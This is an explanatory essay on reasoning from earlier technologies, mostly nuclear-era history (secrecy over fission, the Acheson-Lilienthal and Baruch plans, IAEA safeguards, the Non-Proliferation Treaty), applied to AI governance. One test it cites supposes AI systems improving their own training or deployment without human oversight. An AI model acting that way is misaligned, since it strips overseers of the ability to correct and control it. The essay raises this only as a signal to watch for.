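# Earlier technological transitions as a guide to institutional conduct when a new technology seems to begin an era

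## What is an argument from an earlier technology, and what makes an era new?

When a powerful technology appears, politicians, scientists and companies often look to an earlier one for guidance, such as nuclear energy, genetic engineering or the internet. They make an argument from precedent when they conclude that institutions should now do what governments and laboratories did then, or should avoid the same mistake. This argument often comes with a new-era judgement, the claim that a technology changes conditions so much that existing rules of conduct no longer fit. Some of those rules are laws. Others are norms of conduct, expectations that states, firms or scientists share whether or not a law backs them, such as the expectation that researchers publish what they find. Arguments from precedent and new-era judgements are common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) but are much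 older than AI.

Albert Einstein stated the new-era judgement in a telegram of 24 May 1946 to several hundred prominent Americans. "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking," he wrote, in the wording that Today in Science History gives, and he warned that the world was drifting toward catastrophe as a result. Einstein chaired the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which wanted $200,000 for a national campaign to persuade the public that "a new type of thinking" was essential to survival, according to the next day's New York Times report, reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*. Many people asked him what he meant. He answered that June, in a reply excerpted in the quotation collection WIST, that past thinking and methods had not prevented world wars and that future thinking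 must prevent them.

The telegram asserts that conditions have changed and that conduct has not kept up, but it does not explain why the old conduct no longer works. Einstein (1947) gave a reason in a fund-raising letter the following January, writing that atomic energy did not fit "the outmoded concept of narrow nationalisms", because "there is no secret and there is no defense". A state that relies on secrecy and its own defences for security has a reason to change course if both have stopped working. A reader can check this new-era judgement because Einstein names the conditions on which the old rules depended and claims that they have gone. Someone who disagrees can try to show that secrets would last longer or that some defence was possible.

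### The four steps

Einstein's answer of June 1946 was also a small argument from precedent, since it reasoned from the failure of earlier methods to the need for different ones. Spelled out in full, an argument from an earlier technology has four steps:

1. An earlier technology (the source case) changed the conditions under which institutions acted.
2. Institutions changed their conduct in response, or failed to, and certain results followed.
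3. The present technology (the target case) is like the earlier one in the respects that produced those results.
4. Institutions should therefore act in a stated way now.

The argument can fail at any of these steps. Step 2 makes a causal claim as well as a historical one, because it says the results came from what institutions did and not from something else happening at the time. That is hard to establish when history has run only once. Step 4 moves from what is likely to happen to what somebody ought to do, which requires a judgement about the burdens involved and who should bear them. Similarities between two technologies can't settle that, so two people who agree on the first three steps can still disagree about the fourth.

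Step 3 is where the comparison itself happens, and it has attracted a large literature in philosophy and psychology.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Three British court cases show the problem on a small scale. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer maker liable to a consumer made ill by a dead snail in the bottle. The court reasoned that the maker could foresee harm if it took no care, and that the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. In 1941 a court extended this principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

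An argument from an earlier case to a new one depends on whether the reason for liability in the first is also present in the second. The argument from a bottle of ginger beer succeeds for a lift, which is nothing like a bottle, but fails for a crane, which is quite a lot like a lift.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A source S is similar to a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and a rule that every similarity makes it more likely and every difference makes it less likely would permit absurd inferences. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" behaves, logically, just as "is congruent with" does. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups,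 but it would be absurd to conclude from this that congruent lines do too.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better test in 1966. She laid out an analogy as a two-column table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the columns, such as the fact that Earth and Mars both orbit the sun. Vertical relations hold within a column, and the important ones are causal. Hesse required that any feature carried over to the target be causally connected, in the source, to the features the two cases share. There must also be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target. She also held that an analogy fails once an essential property of the source is found to be missing from the target. For example, physicists had long modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Conservation is essential to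 fluid flow, so Hesse thought the analogy failed once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

Her test is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that lightning too would be drawn to pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but his inference was still reasonable. However, Franklin ended his list by calling for an experiment to test it. A government that reasons from nuclear history to a new technology usually cannot run such an experiment before it must decide, so it needs the causal link more than Franklin did.

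In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner treats two situations as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, even if the things in them look different. People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, particularly causal ones, over isolated facts. This preference is mostly useful, but the closest structural match is not always the best guide. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support for simple life on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the analogy supports a stronger conclusion about ancient Mars. Anyone comparing technologies likewise has to ask whether a shared feature helped produce the earlier result or hindered it.

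Gentner also reports a study in which Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino gave participants scenarios analogous to scenes from popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent retrieved and used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched. Things that look alike often work alike, and experts get better at recalling cases by their structure, so the effect is less damaging than it sounds. Still, a precedent may come to mind first because of a surface resemblance.

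Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, reduces the test to two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the feature to be carried over. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that no critical difference prevent the same connection from holding in the target. In the ginger beer case, a duty of care follows from foreseeable harm and the lack of any chance to inspect. The workman's chance to inspect the crane is therefore a critical difference, while the crane's size and price are not.

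Under Bartha's conditions, someone who wants to copy an institution from the nuclear age has to say which features of nuclear technology made that institution effective, and then show that the new technology has them. Such arguments also support weaker conclusions than speakers tend to suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between an analogy that makes a conclusion probable to some degree and one that only makes it worth investigating. An argument from one historical case, with a disputed cause, will normally show only that its conclusion is worth investigating. That is useful when an institution is drawing up a list of options, but rather weak as the sole ground for a treaty.

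### Important, unprecedented, and in need of new norms

People who say a technology begins a new era tend to treat three claims as one: that the technology is important, that it is unprecedented, and that it calls for new norms. Each claim needs its own evidence.

An important new technology can make the old rules obsolete in one field but not in another. In the editorial *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945), The New Republic's editors accepted that mastery of atomic power might abolish material want for all time, but doubted that a new source of power could by itself greatly change economic organisation in a world where mechanical power was already commonplace. Their point about the economy is compatible with Einstein's point about war.

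Novelty alone does not justify new norms either. Existing law on negligence or fraud may adequately cover a device that does something no device has done before. And familiar things can require new norms when they become cheap or common enough.

The claim that a technology is unprecedented also conflicts with any argument from precedent, because if nothing like it has ever existed, step 3 has no source case to use. Even so, people who announce new eras cite precedents. In the 1947 letter, Einstein called atomic energy the most revolutionary force since the discovery of fire, which both stresses its novelty and names a predecessor. In a speech published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, told his former colleagues that the real impact of the bomb could only be understood by looking back to the Renaissance, when science seemed to threaten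 the Christian world. He also cited the theory of evolution, and said twice that the analogy was not perfect.

The tension eases once the claim of novelty is more exact, because technologies are new in some respects and old in others. The atomic bomb had no equal in destructive power, but the difficulties of keeping a scientific discovery secret and getting rival states to limit their arms were familiar. Because an analogy rests on relations, even a technology without a close precedent can support one if it stands in a familiar relation to the institutions around it. But the more sweeping the claim of novelty, the fewer features remain to support a lesson from the past, and an advocate who says that everything has changed has no basis for citing what worked before.

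Some writers try to avoid this problem by reasoning from the whole history of upheavals rather than from any one case. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. None was a true singularity, by which he means a break so complete that familiar laws and tools of government stop working. He argues that societies eventually absorbed each shock into new norms and institutions.

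This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the seven are not technologies. More seriously, only a society that survived its upheavals can write such a list, so the list would look much the same whether the danger had been small or large. "Eventually" also includes a great deal of suffering. Makrehchi himself expects AI's ordinary effects to be governable, but he allows for extreme outcomes that might not be and does not conclude that AI is safe.

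His more practical contribution is a set of five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern:

- whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform
- whether the systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
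- whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years, or find themselves overwhelmed within months

With these tests, evidence could count for or against a judgement that a new era has begun, which is true of few such judgements. The tests are still loose, since Makrehchi sets no figure for "materially" or for how much prediction must fail, and one test could easily be met while another is not.

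### The categories and comparisons people use for AI

Many comparisons between AI and earlier technologies rely on one of two categories. A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is used across most of the economy. AI fits both descriptions, and each suggests a different precedent. Makrehchi compares AI as a dual-use technology to nuclear technology, since a model that helps design drugs might also help design a pathogen, and he proposes audits, incident reporting and export controls. For AI as a general-purpose technology, he draws on the Industrial Revolution and proposes retraining, wage insurance and competition policy.

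Neither list is foolish, but calling a technology dual-use cannot justify either of them, since even a kitchen knife is dual-use. Makrehchi notes a difference that could well be critical in Bartha's sense. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas an AI model spreads easily once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public. The fact that both technologies are dual-use therefore does not show that a control based on restricting rare materials would work for AI.

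Earlier technologies are only a small part of what people compare AI with. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them by theme. The table gives one example of each theme and the concerns Maas associates with it.

| Theme | Example | What it brings to the fore |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Opacity, lack of accountability, loss of human control |
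| How AI works | Autocomplete on steroids | Bias, mimicry of intelligence, fundamental limits |
| How people relate to AI | An animal | Protection from abuse, and who answers for harm |
| How people use AI | The new electricity | Use across sectors, and who gains |
| What AI does unintentionally | A pollutant of society | Damage to the quality of online information |

Only a few of the 55 name a technology that opened an era, such as nuclear weapons, electricity or the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for a phrase like "black box", but an argument from precedent can be wrong because it makes factual claims about what happened before and why.

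Maas also describes five stages at which a metaphor can enter policy. At the earliest stage, before any policy exists, metaphors shape what people invent. The phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine on ideological grounds, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

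Next, metaphors influence who studies a technology's effects. The likeness between software code and legal text drew lawyers into the study of code. At the third stage, metaphors help determine which issues reach the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines gained support by emphasizing the injuries those weapons inflict, but the same approach has helped the campaign against "killer robots" less.

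The fourth stage is policymaking, where a metaphor favours some remedies over others. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops influenced the early debate on nanotechnology. Officials who treat AI as a product will think of product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system. Proposals for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency also import assumptions from the nuclear field. However, experiments suggest that a metaphor can shift people's preferred policy without overturning it.

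Finally, comparisons are used in legislation and the courts, where the choice of comparison can decide who pays. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators described the systems as sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies, and compared them instead to an inspector who measures every picture in a gallery. The developers look like infringers under the collage comparison, but may have done nothing that copyright law forbids under the inspector one.

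Once lawmakers have written a comparison or a definition into law, it is difficult to remove, and later technology may not fit it. The Institute for Law & AI survey cites the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters thought of nuclear weapons in space as weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit.

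## What did institutions change when nuclear energy was declared a new age?

Physicists asked one another to change their conduct over nuclear energy seven years before Einstein's telegram. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy, and he published the result almost at once. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would use fission to build a bomb. He had realised in 1933 that if each nuclear reaction released enough neutrons to cause more than one further reaction, the process would multiply into a chain reaction, which could power such a weapon. He therefore asked his colleagues to break with normal scientific practice and stop publishing their discoveries.

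### Keeping fission out of the journals

Szilárd had very little time to keep the idea of a neutron chain reaction secret. Only two people had thought of it in the six years before Hahn's result became public. Afterwards, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all reached it independently within about a week, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Szilárd persuaded Fermi, who was also in New York, to keep quiet, but he failed to persuade Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, who published in *Nature* in March and April 1939. Their second paper measured how many neutrons fission releases and showed there were enough for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

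Szilárd later had more success in persuading physicists to withhold results. Fermi withheld his finding that graphite works as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. In May 1940, the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilárd a draft that explained how to make what is now called plutonium, and agreed to delay publication. The United States later began to block the publication of key results systematically, partly because of Szilárd's campaign.

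It is hard to say how much this secrecy achieved. German physicists had measured graphite badly, and Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably left them dependent on heavy water, whose supply was vulnerable. But Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too had he published it. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals.

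People often cite Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Katja Grace's study of whether that story is true. She found it partly true. Szilárd got many sensitive results withheld, which probably slowed the German project, but this may have mattered little because that project fell behind for unrelated reasons. His patent on the chain reaction achieved less. Patents normally make inventions public, as Grace pointed out to the historian in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, so Szilárd assigned his to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Ord agrees that the patent had almost no strategic effect.

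Secrecy therefore worked better for difficult measurements and unexpected routes, such as plutonium, than for ideas that several physicists were likely to reach. Three physicists reached one such idea within a week, so withholding it could gain almost no time, and a single refusal in Paris to keep it secret was enough to defeat the attempt.

### Appeals before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who objected to scientific secrecy on principle, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August to urge less of it. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to open talks on international control before an arms race began. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. It did not explain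 how control would work or be verified.

Churchill remarked that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr only believed he had made an impression, and that Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. The written record favours Zaidi and Dafoe's account. In an aide-mémoire of September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to seek international control of it, and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities.

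Ord argues that, with hindsight, the United States had little to lose by following Bohr's advice to be candid with the Soviet Union. Soviet agents had obtained a summary of Britain's bomb research by September 1941 and learned of the plutonium route to a bomb in March 1943. He leaves open whether candour would have prevented the Cold War, and whether it was the right choice given what Roosevelt knew at the time.

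In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, asked the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The demonstration would take place in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from the United Nations. The Franck Report, named after the committee's chairman, the physicist James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because the basic science was public and no country could control all the world's uranium. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries doubt any later American offer to renounce the weapon.

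A government panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer considered several kinds of demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. In July Szilárd and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms. The petition never reached him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, dismissed many of the signatories.

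The scientists disagreed about the precedent an attack would set. Most thought using the bomb once would make further use more likely. Edward Teller suggested it might instead show people how terrible the weapon was and make nuclear peace more likely. Ord thinks that both effects were probably real and that nobody knows which was stronger.

### An authority to own the dangerous work

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the public, and international control quickly became a popular cause. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes needed an American position to present to the commission, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency.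 Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and did much of the drafting. The State Department's resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The board began from the judgement that inspection alone would not work. If any country could own uranium mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find a small diversion inside a large and lawful industry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore took as its first principle that nations should not carry on "intrinsically dangerous activities" at all. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do so on everyone's behalf. The scheme had five main parts:

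1. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and survey the world continuously for new ones.
2. It would own and run the plants that turn these ores into material for bombs, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.
3. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have them all if the system broke down.
4. Governments could run power reactors and do other research under licence, with fuel from the authority that was supposedly useless for bombs.
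5. Inspectors would look mainly for illicit mining.

This made the inspector's job much easier, because a national uranium mine would itself break the rules and the inspector would not have to work out what the government intended to do with it. If a government seized the authority's plants on its territory, other governments would know at once and would have plants of their own to fall back on. The authority also needed its own research programme because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, it would not otherwise know enough to recognise new threats.

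The fourth part had a technical weakness. The board hoped to "denature" fuel by adding another isotope of the same element, which would make it unsuitable for explosives but leave it usable in a reactor. Because chemical methods cannot separate isotopes of one element, a government would need a large industrial effort to reverse the process. The board admitted that this was possible, but many readers took denaturing for a firm guarantee. After public questions, Groves called together leading project scientists to examine how much safety it offered, according to the State Department's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing has not worked out, and that the planners could plausibly have foreseen this. Without denaturing, it is much harder to separate safe activities from dangerous ones, because an ordinary power reactor is closer to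 being dangerous.

The transition was also difficult. The United States had the only bombs and would keep them until late in the process, while other countries opened their territory. It also had to share what it knew. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Oppenheimer and his colleagues (1946) described this knowledge as part of the American monopoly and accepted that sharing it could speed up a rival's bomb programme. They proposed moving in stages, and expected that governments would probably write the sequence into the authority's charter before ratifying it. This gave each side some assurance about what would come next, although one side still had to act first.

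### What Baruch altered

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan considerably. He opened his presentation on 14 June 1946 by telling delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal.

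| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Violations | Early warning and cooperation | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each state's own laws set the penalties |
| Security Council veto | No specific rule | No veto on atomic matters | The veto applies |
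| First step | Stages fixed in the charter | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on the bomb |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Handed over at the end | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch spent most of his effort on the veto. Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. The survey mattered more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States committed itself. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn what it wanted in the early stages and then go no further.

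The Gromyko Plan had the same fault in reverse, because it required the United States to disarm before anyone could reliably check what the Soviet Union was doing. Historians believe Moscow made the offer mostly for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept it.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No such plan could work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a veto.

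Baruch's changes made an agreement less likely, but the evidence doesn't really suggest that the original plan would have worked, because it also depended on access that Stalin would not give. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, since he had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

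### Why the opening closed

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed to put the world's uranium under "complete control" of an international agency. No other weapon of the 1940s attracted a comparable proposal. To explain how such a radical plan became official policy, Zaidi and Dafoe point to the circumstances. Many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. The last war had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new international organisations, and atomic scientists had great prestige.

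Some of the plan's most powerful supporters had weaker reasons. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Others thought negotiations would please voters, and that the Soviet Union would get the blame if the talks failed. These officials helped the plan become policy but dropped it quickly when circumstances changed.

Hopes for an agreement on nuclear energy faded in February and March 1946, before Baruch had presented his version. Newspapers reported on a Soviet spy ring, George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent his "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation, and the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran. By the middle of the year the Truman administration had given up on an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. A year later Oppenheimer himself urged the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. Governments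 had taken radical proposals seriously for less than a year after Hiroshima.

Bad forecasts also weakened the case for control, because officials who expected a long monopoly on the bomb had little reason to trade it away. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated that another country could catch up within four years. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949, would need twenty years, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could monopolise high-grade uranium. He treated the effort to secure that uranium as a state secret, so few people could challenge his reasoning, and secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilárd from arguing the point properly inside the government.

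American secrecy often misled Americans more than it hindered the Soviet Union. In January 1946 US military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven even at the end of that year. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, however, had given Soviet intelligence a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate was that espionage had yielded 10,000 typed pages in total, and Ord reports that this material probably saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

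The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed perhaps the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb could work. Until then, a government had to risk a fortune without knowing whether a bomb could be built at any price. Trying to remove leaked information could also backfire. The first edition of the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, included a sentence about a problem in reactors. Censors cut it from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned that the problem was important.

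Zaidi and Dafoe don't think better diplomacy or fewer secrets would have saved international control. A monitoring system intrusive enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme, and Soviet leaders also feared that openness might weaken their rule. Success would probably have required a quite different history, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status or two powers with roughly equal weapons. Because this is a single case, they draw their lessons more from how people made decisions than from the outcome.

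In the 1970s, Congress was still studying the Baruch Plan's failure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, issued as American negotiators prepared for a second round of talks on limiting strategic arms, presented that failure as a source of lessons for them. The argument from precedent was fairly strong, since the same two rivals still disagreed about inspection.

### Atoms for Peace and safeguards

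By 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to bargain with, because the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, President Eisenhower said that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would spread further. He proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for power, medicine and agriculture.

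The consultants' 1946 plan would have kept dangerous materials and plants out of national hands. Eisenhower took almost the opposite approach, offering to help countries acquire nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully. He also hoped that donations of nuclear material would shrink military stockpiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under its Statute, it was to spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, so far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. Its fuel bank never became large, and supplier countries arranged most assistance directly with the recipients.

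The duty to prevent military use led to safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check whether anyone is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. They start with bookkeeping. A plant's operator records all the material that enters or leaves an area, and at intervals measures what is there. Inspectors then compare the two:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

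If measurements were perfect and no nuclear material were lost or stolen, the measured amount would match the operator's records. Inspectors take their own measurements to check the operator's figures, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb before someone could turn it into a weapon. It sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

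Small diversions of plutonium are hard to detect at large plants. If a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency wants to detect. Seals, cameras and frequent checks help, but they can't remove the uncertainty. Safeguards can warn others that a government is diverting material, but they can't physically stop it. For decades, they also concentrated on sites that governments had declared.

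The board of consultants had predicted much of this in 1946, when it rejected relying on inspection alone. Governments adopted inspection anyway because admitting inspectors was much easier for them than giving up their plants.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many more people demanded an end to nuclear testing after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests, and campaigns against fallout then grew in many countries.

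The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for underground nuclear tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That August, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries and Britain agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect a violation without entering the other's territory.

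Limiting the ban in this way let the negotiators avoid the obstacle that had blocked control in 1946. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for nearly three decades. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, divides its members into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise not to pass them on and to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Both groups keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty wrote an existing inequality into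 law, whereas the Baruch Plan would eventually have left no country with a bomb of its own. India refused to join partly because of this inequality.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread, but so did American alliances, which protected countries such as West Germany and Japan that had no bombs of their own. Kennedy's estimate may also have been too high.

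### How peaceful assistance contributed to India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement and for which the United States had provided heavy water. India separated the plutonium at its own plant near Bombay, using a chemical process that the United States had declassified in the Atoms for Peace years. American laboratories had also trained many Indian nuclear scientists.

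India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements predated the IAEA's safeguards and gave inspectors no right to check the reactor. The Indian government called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. Canada rejected this and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. India's reading was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had its own programme for digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Because a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already banned all nuclear explosives for states without nuclear weapons, whatever their stated purpose, but India had not joined it.

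India's motive for building a bomb had more to do with its defeat by China in 1962 and China's first nuclear test two years later than with the assistance. Its capable physicists might have built one without help, but the reactor, heavy water and training probably shortened the work considerably. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports, including safeguards and particular restraint over equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. These conditions revived, in a weaker form, the 1946 distinction between safe activities that nations could carry on and dangerous ones that they should not.

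### Why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although several have fought wars while they had one. This important change in conduct did not come from any of these agreements. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that much of it is explained by a taboo, a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong. Anti-nuclear movements, non-nuclear states and Soviet diplomacy all helped to create the taboo, and every year without use made it stronger.

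The rival explanation is deterrence, that leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation. This explains the restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union once both had large arsenals, but it explains American restraint in Korea and Vietnam less well, because the direct opponents there had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald finds that Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, resented the distinction people drew between nuclear and other weapons and wanted to break it down. Their resentment is good evidence that the distinction constrained them even though they did not believe in it.

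Defenders of deterrence can reply that North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, and that the United States wanted to save its bombs for a war in Europe. The United States also had practical reasons for restraint during its monopoly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, poor information about targets, and a public tired of war. In 1947 a majority of Americans told pollsters they were willing to start an atomic war. This is consistent with Tannenwald's account, because she thinks the taboo hardly existed in 1945 and grew later, but it means the norm cannot explain restraint in the first few years.

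Leaders might refrain from using nuclear weapons because of a taboo or because they fear retaliation. Separating these explanations requires a war in which nuclear weapons were militarily useful and retaliation was unlikely. The Gulf War of 1991 comes fairly close, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Moscow was not going to fight for it. Tannenwald finds that American leaders never seriously considered a nuclear attack, which fits a taboo. But they also expected to win easily without nuclear weapons, which could also explain their restraint.

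## Does nuclear history guide conduct over artificial intelligence?

Nuclear weapons have become the usual precedent for AI. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks article, that the comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others and now appears throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. But the people who make it want very different things. Some want a government to race for the most powerful AI, as the United States raced for the bomb. Others want international inspectors, tight control of the chips that AI needs, or a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

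### Four proposals from one history

Officials in Washington have supported the idea of a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons cites both.

The original Manhattan Project produced a bomb before any rival had one, but it is a less encouraging precedent than that suggests. The German programme that the United States feared turned out to be far behind, and Soviet espionage helped to cut the American lead to four years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Toby Ord's argument from those leaks that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas, and that rival teams would stay close behind.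 A developer therefore can't plan to win first and work out how to make its system safe afterwards.

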